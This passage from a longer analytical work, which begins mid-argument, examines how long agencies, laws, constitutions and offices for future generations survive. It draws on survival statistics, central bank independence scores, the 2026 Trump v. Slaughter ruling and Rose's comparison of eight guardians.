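Short sessions and small payments could bias the results in either direction. Caldwell and Eve's builders earned an average of £3.14, so they had little money to lose by keeping an inherited design, and a norm that survives when so little is at stake might not survive a budget crisis. But Baum and colleagues' groups lasted only two to three hours, which is too short for anyone to build a career or a business around a rule and then fight to keep it. The experiments therefore leave out one of the main forces that could make real goals last. A closer test would pay some newcomers to overturn the norm, or let each generation vote on whether to keep the voting rule.

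## Survival statistics for agencies, laws and constitutions

Researchers have compiled long lists of agencies, laws and constitutions, with the dates each began and ended. Because the lists include those that no longer exist, they are less prone to survivorship bias.

### Hazard rates and unfinished lives

The basic quantity in these studies is the hazard rate, the chance that an institution still in existence will end within a given period, usually a year. If the annual hazard *h* stays constant, the share surviving after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. At a hazard of 4 percent, about 44 percent survive 20 years and about 13 percent survive 50. Halving the hazard to 2 percent raises those shares to about 67 and 36 percent.

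Most studies end while many of the institutions they follow are still running. Leaving those institutions out would make lifespans look too short, because the longest-lived are the most likely to be missing. Treating them as if they had ended with the study would also make lifespans look too short. Statisticians instead call these lifespans "censored" and count each institution only for the years they observed it. Suppose 100 agencies reach their eighth year and 4 end during it, so the hazard, or chance of ending, that year is 4 percent. Another 30 are too young for the study to have followed them further, so they drop out of the next year's calculation without counting as deaths. If 3 of the remaining 66 end in their ninth year, the hazard that year is 3/66, or 4.5 percent. The chance of surviving both years is 0.96 × 0.955, or about 92 percent.

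### Whether American agencies are nearly immortal

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman examined 421 American federal agencies, found that only 27 had ended, and concluded that agencies were very durable, though not immortal. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, argued that this result came largely from how Kaufman chose his sample. Kaufman had used the agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950. Most of the agencies on the 1973 list also had almost no chance of being counted as dead, because he had selected them for being alive. Of the agencies that existed in 1923, about 15 percent ended over the next fifty years, a hazard of only 0.3 percent a year.

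Lewis started with the government's manual, which has an appendix of abolished agencies, and found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed, which is 59 percent, though the article prints 62. The agencies had existed for a combined 6,550 years, so the average hazard was 251/6,550, or 3.8 percent a year, more than ten times the figure for Kaufman's 1923 group.

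Some of that gap may be real. Kaufman's older agencies had already survived their early years, and all of them belonged to executive departments, where agencies may be safer than elsewhere in the government. Lewis accepts that older agencies more often had a statutory basis, but suspects that they also seem durable because people have forgotten the ones that disappeared, such as the Grain Futures Administration.

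Political turnover was one of the main reasons agencies were terminated. An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office at its creation. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government, because an agency's defenders are more likely to control one of the branches when government is divided. A new majority in the House of Representatives made little difference by itself, but the risk more than tripled when control of both branches switched from one party to the other. For example, if a yearly risk of 4 percent rises to 12 percent, an agency's chance of lasting the next four years falls from 85 percent to 60 percent.

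Lewis left out bodies that only give advice. That excludes most guardians for future generations, so these rates are only a rough guide to how long such offices might last.

### Protection from the president

If agencies end this often, the protections that founders give them may be worth little. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) tested this with nearly the same data, 423 agencies of which 250 had ended. The model estimates how each feature changes an agency's lifetime when the others stay the same.

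| Feature | Multiplies expected lifetime by | Chance of surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies created by executive action |
| The White House budget office has no normal review of its budget request | 4.1 | About 60 percent, against 20 |
| Only a limited number of its leaders may come from one party | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
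| Its leaders serve fixed terms | 1.5 | About 35 percent, against 25 |
| A board or commission runs it | 0.5 | About a third as high |

The multipliers follow from the model's coefficients and can be combined. A commission whose members serve fixed terms has an expected lifetime about three-quarters that of an ordinary bureau. Adding a limit on how many members can come from one party raises it to about two and a half times the bureau's. Putting a committee in charge therefore seems to offer no protection unless other rules come with it.

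These estimates are rough, partly because only 23 agencies had a party limit and only 39 were exempt from normal budget review. Within the margin of error, agencies with fixed terms could last anywhere from about a fifth less time to almost three times as long. The fifty-year figures also depend heavily on the model, because the data cover only 52 years and few agencies were created early enough to be observed at age fifty.

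Exempting an agency from presidential reorganisation plans appears to protect it even more, but there is even less evidence for this. For much of the period, a president could submit a plan to reorganise or abolish agencies, and it took effect unless Congress acted to stop it. Congress exempted some agencies. Only one of these ended, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, and Lewis warns that so few endings may exaggerate the effect.

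Most theorists assume that insulation helps an agency last by making it harder to close. Lewis thinks it also gives Congress less reason to close it. Presidents' views differ widely from one administration to the next, while those of the middle member of Congress change slowly, so an agency that presidents can't easily steer stays closer to what Congress wants. The evidence for this is that agencies with fixed terms and party limits lasted longer, even though these features do almost nothing to make closure legally harder. But Lewis had no measure of what agencies did, and assumed that insulated ones followed more moderate policies. If this explanation is right, insulated agencies last partly because they stay near the political centre, which won't suit a goal that was ambitious from the start.

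### Support at the founding

Insulated agencies may have lasted because they were popular rather than because they were insulated. An agency with broad support can win strong legal protection when it begins, and the same supporters can defend it decades later. This problem is especially serious for statutes, because passing one is already a sign of support. A statute normally needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, while an executive order needs only the president.

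The comparison can be misleading. Suppose legal protection has no effect, but agencies with broad support face a 2 percent risk of termination each year and the rest face a 6 percent risk. If three-quarters of protected agencies and one-quarter of unprotected ones have broad support, about 65 percent of the protected agencies and 48 percent of the unprotected ones survive 15 years. This hypothetical gap of 17 points is slightly larger than the 10 to 15 points that Lewis estimates for statutes over the same period.

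Lewis's model controls for the type of work an agency does and whether government was divided when it began. Other versions add the size of the majority, how long it had held power, and the founding year, and the main results held in all of them. But none of these variables measures how many groups wanted a particular agency or how much they cared, and Lewis acknowledges that a direct measure of support from an agency's clients would have been better. Even after controlling for legal design, regulatory agencies had about a 48 percent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies.

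If founders mostly insulated agencies that had powerful enemies, the true effect of protection could be larger than the estimates. A cleaner test would follow many agencies after a court removed the same protection from all of them at once. Trump v. Slaughter, a Supreme Court case on a president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions, concerns this kind of change.

### The most dangerous age

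In 1967 the economist Anthony Downs argued that a government bureau is most at risk when it is new and becomes safer as it gathers clients who will defend it. Insulation theory suggests that the risk instead grows with age, because the founding coalition is strongest at the start and later breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, propose that the risk rises and then falls. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to undo, and politicians learn how good it is mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters. They therefore give new agencies time and close the worst ones after enough bad news, so the agencies that remain are mostly sound. This explains the later fall in risk without policy feedback.

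The records of 398 agencies, 227 of which had ended, broadly fit this pattern, but the age of greatest risk is unclear. The article's abstract puts it at five years and its conclusion at twelve, while separate estimates of the risk at each age are about equally high at two and five years. There is fairly strong evidence that the risk does not keep rising indefinitely, but weaker evidence that the first year is safer than the fifth, since that difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. If the pattern carries over to AI oversight bodies, the oldest of them are at or approaching the age when they are most likely to be ended.

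Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were safer when the federal government ran a large deficit. Closing an agency brings immediate costs, such as severance pay, and another agency usually has to take over the work, even though politicians often defend closures as a way to save money.

### British agencies under new ministers

Britain provides a test of Moe and Caldwell's prediction that insulation fails in parliamentary systems. *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) covers 723 British arm's-length agencies, which do public work at some distance from ministers, between 1985 and 2008. Agencies set up to make regulation more credible were less likely than others to end in any given year. Agencies with two of the more independent legal forms also tended to last longer. Insulation may therefore work even where repeal is easy, though British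 founders, like American ones, may have given it to agencies that would have lasted anyway.

A change of governing party made no difference to the risk in this sample. But Britain had only one such change in those years, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 1997, so the result is weak evidence that agencies are safe from a hostile party.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues found that politics did matter for a narrower group, Britain's executive agencies, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those that received a lot of media attention. This can happen without an election, since new ministers often come from the same party as their predecessors and still want to make a mark. Financial autonomy gave agencies some protection, but meeting performance targets did not, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies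 they succeeded. These findings fit badly with the theory that politicians close agencies after learning that they work poorly, unless the official targets missed the failures that ministers cared about.

Debt also had a different effect in Britain, where Greasley and Hanretty found that heavily indebted governments closed more agencies. In the United States, deficits seemed to protect agencies. An agency design that looks safe during a budget crisis in one country may therefore not be safe in another.

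### Programmes, laws and constitutions

A programme can end while the agency that ran it continues. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed the American domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. Congress was more likely to end, restructure or cut a programme when its party make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had enacted the programme. The study included changes in funding as well as formal endings, so it comes closer to measuring whether a goal still guides conduct than a count of formal endings alone would.

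Research on important American laws has mostly looked at amendment. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that later Congresses were more likely to amend laws made by diverse coalitions than those made by strong, unified ones. This complicates the idea that broad support explains durability. A diverse coalition may have to accept a compromise that none of its members likes much, while a unified one can write the law it wants and protect it. But an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Norway's decision to lower the expected return on its oil fund, for example, would count as a change to the original bargain, although it served the spending rule's purpose.

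Constitutions have lasted only 17 years on average since 1789, according to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), although they should be the hardest texts to replace. A summary of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than nineteen years, but the publisher's description gives the figure as nine. Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years. A median of nineteen years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 3.6 percent a year, close to the average for Lewis's agencies. With a median of nine years, the hazard would be about 7.4 percent.

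Wars and other crises endanger constitutions, and so do ambitious leaders who find the rules in their way. Constitutions tended to last longer when many groups took part in making them, when they were written in specific terms, and when they were fairly easy to amend. The Comparative Constitutions Project explains in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* that people will be forced to replace a text too rigid to adjust to new circumstances.

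This seems to conflict with the American evidence, in which agencies that were harder to abolish lasted longer. The conflict is smaller if amendment and replacement are different ways of leaving the same commitment. People who dislike one clause can fix it and keep the rest if small changes are possible, but otherwise they may have to throw out the whole text. Making amendment harder then protects each clause while things are going well, but makes replacement more attractive in a crisis. For a savings fund or a carbon budget, this is a reason to let later governments adjust the numbers through an open procedure while making the purpose harder to remove.

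The same distinction may explain why inclusion helps constitutions endure while laws from diverse coalitions are amended sooner. A bargain among many groups may need frequent repairs but still have enough supporters to prevent outright repeal. No single study has tested this across both constitutions and laws. The link between flexibility and endurance also may not be causal. Countries whose factions already trust each other may be more willing to adopt an easy amendment rule, and their constitutions might have lasted under a stricter one.

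An easily amended constitution can also survive while losing the clause that mattered most. It would count as long-lived when measured from its founding date, even if later governments had removed a promise to future generations.

### What counts as an ending

Agency statistics have a similar weakness. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that rule, the American AI centre's first two changes of name would not count as deaths, and the data wouldn't include its silence about its research. Lewis notes that the death rate might be higher if it included agencies whose missions had changed beyond recognition.

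Other agencies' deaths did little harm to their goals. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The government replaced four older narcotics agencies with the Drug Enforcement Administration while expanding its commitment to their work. Lewis counts such cases as terminations because the study measures how long an organisation's structure lasts. In almost every termination the functions moved elsewhere, so the 59 percent death rate doesn't measure how many public goals disappeared.

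Carpenter and Lewis also left out agencies that lost most of their money or power but still existed in law. They thought such cases were rare and often led to formal closure later. This omission now looks more serious. The US Agency for International Development survived an effort to abolish it in 2001, but in 2025 the Trump administration ended most of its programmes and moved what remained into the State Department without waiting for Congress to abolish it.

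Lewis's data end in 1997, so they can't show whether the American closures of 2025 and 2026 raised the overall hazard. The older figures would predict more closures under the political conditions of 2025, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The aid agency dated from 1961, when Democrats held all three. The method of closure is harder to fit into the old pattern. Statutory agencies lasted longer in Lewis's sample partly because ending one normally required Congress to act. If a president can empty such an agency and leave the legal closure for later, a statute will protect its work less well than the survival figures suggest.

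## Statistics and court rulings on legal independence

Legal independence is meant to keep agencies to their purpose, and a count of surviving agencies can't show whether they kept to it. The law may give officials long terms, a separate budget or removal protection, which means the government may dismiss them only for stated causes such as misconduct. Central banks are the most studied case. Almost every country has one, and most aim for low inflation, which outsiders can check every month.

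### Scoring the independence of central banks

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. Each score is a weighted average of 16 features of the law, each coded from 0 (least independent) to 1. Limits on lending to the government count for half of the score, and rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal count for a fifth. The rest depends on who sets monetary policy and whether stable prices are the bank's main legal objective.

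The cabinet might appoint a governor (0.25) for seven years (0.75). If the governor may hold no other government post (1) and ministers can dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), the four scores average 0.71, which adds 0.14 to the bank's total. If ministers could instead dismiss the governor at any time for any reason, the dismissal score would drop to 0, but the bank's total would fall by only 0.04. A bank can therefore have a high score even if its governor has very little protection from dismissal.

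Practice can also differ from the statute. In Argentina the central bank governor's legal term was four years, but by custom governors offered to resign when a new government or finance minister took office, and the country averaged almost one new governor a year. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti counted changes of governor in each country they studied. They suggested that a central bank is probably dependent if it changes governors more often than about once every four or five years, because few governors would then outlast the government that chose them.

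Industrial countries whose laws gave central banks more independence tended to have lower inflation. Developing countries did not show this pattern, but those that changed central bank governors more often tended to have higher inflation. Legal independence seems to matter mainly where governments usually follow the law. Turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence, since a governor who does whatever the finance minister asks may keep the job for decades, and high inflation may cause a governor to lose it.

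*The political economy of reforms in central bank design* (Romelli, 2022) extended the scoring to 154 countries from 1972 to 2017, using 42 criteria. The yearly scores show when each country changed its law, which helps with an old argument over whether independence lowers inflation or whether societies that already dislike inflation are more willing to grant independence. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a strong financial sector, which loses from inflation, produces both independence and low inflation. If he is right, a country without such a sector would gain little from copying the law.

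Romelli found that countries were more likely to strengthen central bank independence when they had an IMF loan programme or when their neighbours had more independent central banks. These reforms are a better test of whether independence lowers inflation than home-grown ones, because they depend less on an existing dislike of inflation. But a government that changes its law to get a loan may not intend to obey the new law, and many of the reforms came in the 1990s, when inflation was falling in much of the world anyway. Legal independence probably lowers inflation where governments respect the law. It is still unclear how much of the effect comes from the statute and how much from the people who wanted it, as it is for the American agencies that Lewis studied.

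### Removal protection at American agencies

In *Testing the Independence Hypothesis*, Jones, Lindley and Smith (2025) studied removal protection on its own. In 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down the removal protection of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a small body that inspects company auditors. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the board with the change over the same period at bodies the ruling did not affect. If early departures rose by 3 percentage points at the board and by 2 points at the other bodies, for example, the method would attribute 1 point to the ruling.

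The study found no change for eight years. Then, from June 2018 to March 2023, a member's risk of leaving early was 373 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, or nearly five times as high.

Jones and colleagues explain the delay by partisanship. As long as both parties want an agency insulated, neither has much reason to push out its members, so the legal protection is redundant. It starts to matter when the agency becomes partisan and its leaders disagree with the government. On this account, decades without a dismissal are poor evidence that removal protection is useless. But the data come from one small board with few departures, and other causes could have intervened over eight years. The departure figures also don't show whether the board inspected auditors any differently.

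Custom can also protect officials. The law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, does not protect its commissioners from removal, yet the commission generally kept its independence, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In the Argentine case, by contrast, custom removed the protection that the statute gave.

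*The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) tests the usual claim that independent agencies are more expert and less political than ordinary departments. It uses surveys of American officials from 2014, under a Democratic president, and 2020, under a Republican one, with responses from 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives. The responses indicated that independent agencies were no more expert than executive ones and had less influence, and that their policies were neither particularly stable nor well insulated from politicians.

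Presidents could already control these agencies in other ways, by choosing the chairs and filling vacancies with members of their own party. Either the president or the Senate could also leave seats empty until an agency lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. Under President Obama, Senate Republicans effectively disabled the National Labor Relations Board by refusing to confirm his nominees. Small agencies had the opposite problem of not getting much attention from either Congress or the White House. Devins and Lewis advise Congress to stop using the independent design for new programmes.

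These are officials' opinions, and independent agencies do different work from executive ones, so the design may not explain the gap in influence. David Lewis also compiled the survival figures, in which agencies with fixed terms and party limits tended to last longer. The two results could both be true if these features help an agency survive while presidents change what it does.

Devins and Lewis concluded that the legal fight over independent agencies had fairly low stakes. That was easier to believe in 2023, when presidents rarely dismissed protected officials. President Trump has dismissed dozens of them since January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). He probably would not have needed to dismiss them if he had already controlled their agencies.

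### The end of a New Deal precedent

One of those officials was Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress created the commission in 1914 with five members, no more than three of them from one party. Members served seven-year terms, and the law let a president dismiss one early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Slaughter, whom he had first nominated in 2018, and the other remaining Democrat. He alleged none of the three causes and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

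Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. An appeals court let the order stand because the Supreme Court had upheld the same clause for the same agency in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, two years into Humphrey's term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court had ruled in 1926 that presidents could dismiss executive officers such as postmasters at will. In 1935 it held unanimously that this power did not extend to commissioners, because the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

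Removal protection may not preserve an agency's goal, because it protects whoever holds the post, whatever that person thinks of the agency's purpose. Humphrey had publicly called the commission "an instrument of oppression", so the clause would have protected an official who disliked much of what his agency did.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out all the laws alone, so others must use that power on the president's behalf. Roberts reasoned that they remain answerable only if the president can dismiss them at will. He added that the first Congress had accepted this view when it set up the first executive departments in 1789.

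The majority still had to show that the commission uses executive power. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings and sues in federal court, and the majority held that all three are executive tasks. Earlier judges had called such work "quasi-legislative" or "quasi-judicial", but Roberts thought these labels had never made much sense.

### Accountability or continuity

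The case for the ruling is that someone voters can remove should be responsible for how the government uses its power. The commission enforces about 80 statutes, decides which business practices are "unfair", and in 2025 won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Members whom the president can't dismiss may use these powers for years against the wishes of the elected government. Giving the president the power to dismiss them lets the public know whom to blame. Roberts also argued that shielding agencies from the president doesn't free them from politics, because Congress gains influence over them instead. A new majority elected on a promise of different rules has a strong claim to see them carried out.

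Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, agreed that accountability is valuable but thought Congress was entitled to balance it against continuity and impartiality. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and the convention that drafted it did not discuss a presidential power of dismissal. Since 1887, Congress has protected commission members from at-will dismissal in laws signed by presidents of both parties. It created the Federal Trade Commission partly to provide "a continuous policy" that would not change with each new president.

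Goal persistence is the best argument against the ruling. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can also remove every member of the opposing party or end seven-year terms after one year, which defeats the other safeguards. The commission had only two members left when the Supreme Court decided the case. Elections are also a weak safeguard for long-term goals, because future people have no vote.

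Part of the dissent's evidence weakens this argument, though. Sotomayor argued that presidents already had enough influence, pointing out that the commission's priorities had shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. If so, removal protection did not keep policy continuous. It may have slowed or limited the changes, but neither the dissent nor the majority measured whether it did.

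Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the ruling's consequences. Congress gave these agencies broad powers on the understanding that presidents would not fully control them. The president now in effect holds those powers and can veto any attempt to take them back, so Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers to recover what it granted by a simple majority.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

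On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) summarises the case. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor with a 14-year term, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court held that he first had to give her notice and a chance to respond, and that judges could review his reasons. She keeps her post while the case continues, but whether he may eventually dismiss her is still open.

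The majority defended the exception with history. The first Congress founded a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders, and a second bank later had similar independence. The Court saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. It did not base its decision on the evidence on inflation, so another agency could have an equally good practical case for independence and still lose its protection because nothing like it existed in the 1790s.

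The exception for the Federal Reserve looks less secure than the rule. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the decisions, and Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only monetary policy should qualify. The Federal Reserve also has powers like the trade commission's, such as the power to seek penalties of up to $1 million a day.

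### One doctrine, many agencies

*Slaughter* directly concerned one commission, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now remove members of dozens of others at will. Opponents would have had to win votes in Congress and defeat each agency's supporters to repeal these members' protections by statute. A single judgment was enough because the agencies all relied on the 1935 precedent. The protection clauses are still in the statute book, another case of a text that remains after the conduct it required has ended.

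A protection that rests on one legal doctrine ends when the doctrine does. Such a protection can still be worth having, since *Humphrey's Executor* lasted 91 years, far longer than the average constitution. But because the agencies all relied on the same doctrine, observers could infer little from one agency's survival about the risk to the rest.

Congress can still require a quorum, or demand more than a bare majority for important decisions. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority a veto. A president could dismiss the minority, but the commission could then not make those decisions at all. Such rules may stop a hostile government from using an agency for its own ends, but they can't make the agency pursue its original goal.

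The ruling also creates the test that the survival statistics lacked, because many agencies have lost the same protection at once. Judging by the auditing board's eight-year delay, the results may take years to appear. The comparison will also be imperfect, because Trump began dismissing protected officials well before the judgment.

*Slaughter* interprets Article II of the US constitution, so it has no legal force in other countries. Officials in Britain, New Zealand and Norway instead face the risk that a parliamentary majority will repeal the statute that protects them. In the euro area, an EU treaty protects the governors of national central banks, and every member state would have to agree to change it. Even within the United States, *Slaughter* concerns the president's control of federal officers and does not settle when a state governor may dismiss the trustees of a state body, such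 as Alaska's savings fund.

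## Case comparisons of offices for future generations

Lewis's survival data exclude advisory bodies, and there are too few offices for future generations to produce reliable statistics. The main evidence on how long these offices last is therefore Rose's comparison of eight independent guardians. Rose left out a ninth, a Welsh commissioner who served from 2011 to 2015, because that post was a stopgap.

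### A score for formal power

Rose scored each guardian out of 21 for its formal power to influence political decisions, with one point for each feature it has. The features fall into four groups. The first is the guardian's instruments, such as giving advice, auditing ministries or delaying a bill. The second is which of the five stages of policymaking it can enter, from setting the agenda to evaluating results. The third is how many of the three branches of government it can address, and the fourth is the strength of its legal basis.

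| Guardian | Years | Score out of 21 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, ombudsman | 2008–2011 | 19 | A new majority replaced it with a weaker post |
| Israel, commissioner | 2001–2006 | 15 | Parliament left the post empty |
| Hungary, deputy commissioner | Since 2012 | 13 | Still active |
| Wales, commissioner | Since 2016 | 12 | Still active |
| Canada, commissioner | Since 1996 | Fifth highest | Still active |
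| Malta, guardian | Since 2012 | Near the bottom, tied with Britain | Still active |
| Britain, Sustainable Development Commission | 2000–2011 | Near the bottom, tied with Malta | The government closed it |
| France, council | 1993–1995 | 6 | The government left its seats empty |

The score is a rough measure. Every point has the same weight, so the power to delay a bill counts the same as the power to run public events. Rose also left out staff and money, which are hard to compare across countries. Britain's commission has the same score as Malta's guardian, although the commission had 60 employees and the guardian began with so little money that its members stepped down.

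The score records what the founders allowed a guardian to do, so it doesn't measure influence either. Ministers can ignore a guardian with many powers or listen to one with very few.

Rose also classed the guardians as strong or weak. A strong guardian has a legal basis at least as firm as an act of parliament and at least one hard power, meaning one that others can't ignore. Only Hungary's ombudsman, Israel's commissioner and the Welsh commissioner qualify. Hungary's deputy commissioner scores one point higher than the Welsh commissioner but counts as weak because it has several soft powers and no hard ones.

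### Two objections to strong guardians

The philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Jensen doubt that a democracy could create a strong guardian. They argue that politicians and voters who cared enough about future people to give them a powerful representative would hardly need one, while those who don't care won't create an office that constrains them. Kates compares creating such an office to pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps, though he accepts that it might be possible if other reforms first changed politicians' incentives.

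Rose tested this by checking whether strong guardians began under five unusually favourable conditions: few parties in government, recently changed institutions, strong growth, low unemployment, and a public that valued things like environmental protection. Wales met four of these and was in the middle on the number of parties. Hungary met only the first, and Israel met none. Yet Hungary and Israel created the two most powerful guardians in the study.

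Rose found three strong guardians, which is good evidence against the claim that they are impossible. It is weaker evidence against the claim that short-term politics usually prevents them, because Rose found so few and nobody has counted the failed attempts. Israel's guardian came about largely because one member of parliament made a convincing case. Perhaps parliaments sometimes approve such an office without expecting it to use its powers much.

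Several scholars, including the political scientist Jonathan Boston, argue that strong guardians can be created but can't last, because once an unelected official starts obstructing elected politicians, the politicians will call the office illegitimate and close it. Rose calls this the inverted bootstrap objection and finds it more convincing, because the two most powerful guardians reportedly ended because of conflicts over their power and independence.

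But the French and British guardians were among the weakest in the study, and they ended too. The French council could do little except give opinions. Its president, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in protest when the government decided to test nuclear weapons, and nobody filled the seats after the first term. Britain's commission depended on ministers for its money, and the coalition government that took office in 2010 closed it, arguing that it had to cut spending. The Climate Change Committee, a British advisory body set up by an act of parliament, survived the same change of government.

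Rose concludes that guardians last best when they have moderate formal power, a firm legal basis, and some mutual dependence with the government or parliament. A very weak guardian may be at risk because it gains few defenders, so a minister can close it with little opposition.

### Whether medium strength is safest

The survivors sit in the middle of the ranking if the tie between Malta and Britain is broken in a way that fits the pattern. If the four closures had been spread randomly among the eight guardians, the survivors would still have been next to each other in the ranking, with a closed guardian above and below them, between 5 and 10 percent of the time. That would be moderately strong evidence if Rose had predicted the pattern in advance. Earlier scholars had predicted that very strong guardians would fail, but the idea that very weak ones are also in danger came from these eight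 cases.

The cases aren't independent either. The most powerful guardian that was closed and the most powerful one that survives are both Hungarian, and the second exists only because a new majority downgraded the first. That one decision therefore counts twice in favour of medium strength. Without the Hungarian pair, the case against strong guardians depends on Israel, which scored three points more than Wales.

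The pattern among the lowest-scoring offices is no stronger. Malta's guardian has the same score as Britain's commission but has survived a change of governing party. When its members resigned over funding, the government increased its budget and staff. If the government had let the office close instead, Rose would have counted a fifth closure and the pattern would have looked very neat.

The biggest problem with the argument for medium strength is that two of the four surviving offices had never been through a change of governing party by the end of 2023, when Rose measured their ages. Hungary's deputy had served only under Fidesz, which created the post, and Labour had led every Welsh government since 1999. The argument depends mostly on these two offices, which scored 13 and 12. Britain's commission and Hungary's ombudsman both closed after their first change of governing party.

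Canada also raises the surviving offices' average age to 15 years, because its commissioner's office was nearly 28 years old. The other three averaged between 10 and 11 years, about as long as Britain's commission lasted. Canada's record is still the most convincing, because its office has survived two changes of governing party.

The Canadian and Hungarian posts may have survived because they sit inside larger agencies, rather than because of their medium strength. Canada's commissioner works inside the office of the auditor general, and Hungary's deputy inside the office of the commissioner for fundamental rights. A government that wants to close either post has to reorganise a larger agency that does other useful work. This fits Levinson's argument that bodies with many tasks are safer than bodies with one. But the arrangement also reduces the two officials' influence, since both depend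 on a superior for staff and money.

### Israel leaves a post empty

The Knesset, the Israeli parliament, wanted a commissioner because, according to one of its documents, politicians sometimes solve today's problems for today's voters in the hope that any later trouble will fall to another government. The commissioner could therefore examine any bill and speak before the committee dealing with it. The commissioner also had a suspensive veto, which could delay a bill but not defeat it. No other guardian in Rose's study could intervene at the point where parliament adopts a law.

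Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, describes the Knesset's rules for filling the post. Candidates needed a relevant degree, at least five years of work in their field, and two years out of politics. A public committee had to nominate at least two people, each supported by at least four of its members. The speaker then made the appointment with the agreement of another parliamentary committee.

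These rules protected the post from an unqualified or partisan commissioner, but not from a vacancy. After the first term ended in 2006, the Knesset left the post empty, so no member had to vote against future generations. As with the Lake Office, the goal's safety depended on how hard it was to abandon by the easiest route.

The Knesset had fought with the commissioner over the office's budget and its influence on parliamentary work. These two causes of the office's closure are hard to separate, but influence was probably the more important one, because an office with four employees can't have cost very much. Public support had grown since the office opened, but it didn't prevent the closure.

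The complaints suggest that the commissioner had influence during those five years. A short-lived office that changes several bad laws may do more for future people than one that publishes reports for thirty years, but nobody has measured these effects well enough to say whether Israel's office did.

### Hungary downgrades an ombudsman

Campaigners and politicians pressed hard for Hungary's ombudsman, which as a result was the best-equipped guardian so far. It had 34 employees, mostly lawyers, with some natural and social scientists. It could go to court and address all the main branches of government, and it had a link to the constitution.

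Constitutional protection did little to preserve Hungary's office for future generations. A two-thirds majority of the single-chamber parliament can change the constitution. In 2010 Fidesz won just over two-thirds of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote, and it wrote a new constitution the next year. In 2012 a deputy commissioner took over responsibility for future generations, with about half the former office's powers, and has to go through a superior to reach the government.

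A two-thirds rule protects an office only where no single party can expect to win two-thirds of the seats. Hungary shows that the label "constitutional" is a poor guide to how hard a rule is to change. Some scholars propose that voters entrench guardians by referendum, an idea that Hungary's case doesn't test.

The ombudsman's strength is also a doubtful explanation for its abolition. The same reform ended the separate ombudsmen for data protection and for minorities, so Fidesz may have wanted fewer independent watchdogs of any kind. In that case, it might have abolished a weaker guardian too. The deputy's survival since then is evidence that the government could tolerate the post, which could be because it is well designed or because it is harmless.

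### Wales before and after a change of government

The Welsh commissioner is the only strong guardian still at work. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created the post and requires 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, to set objectives that serve its seven well-being goals. The commissioner mostly advises and encourages these bodies, but can also investigate them under section 20 of the Act. A body under a section 20 review must take part and reply to the commissioner's recommendations, though it doesn't have to carry them out.

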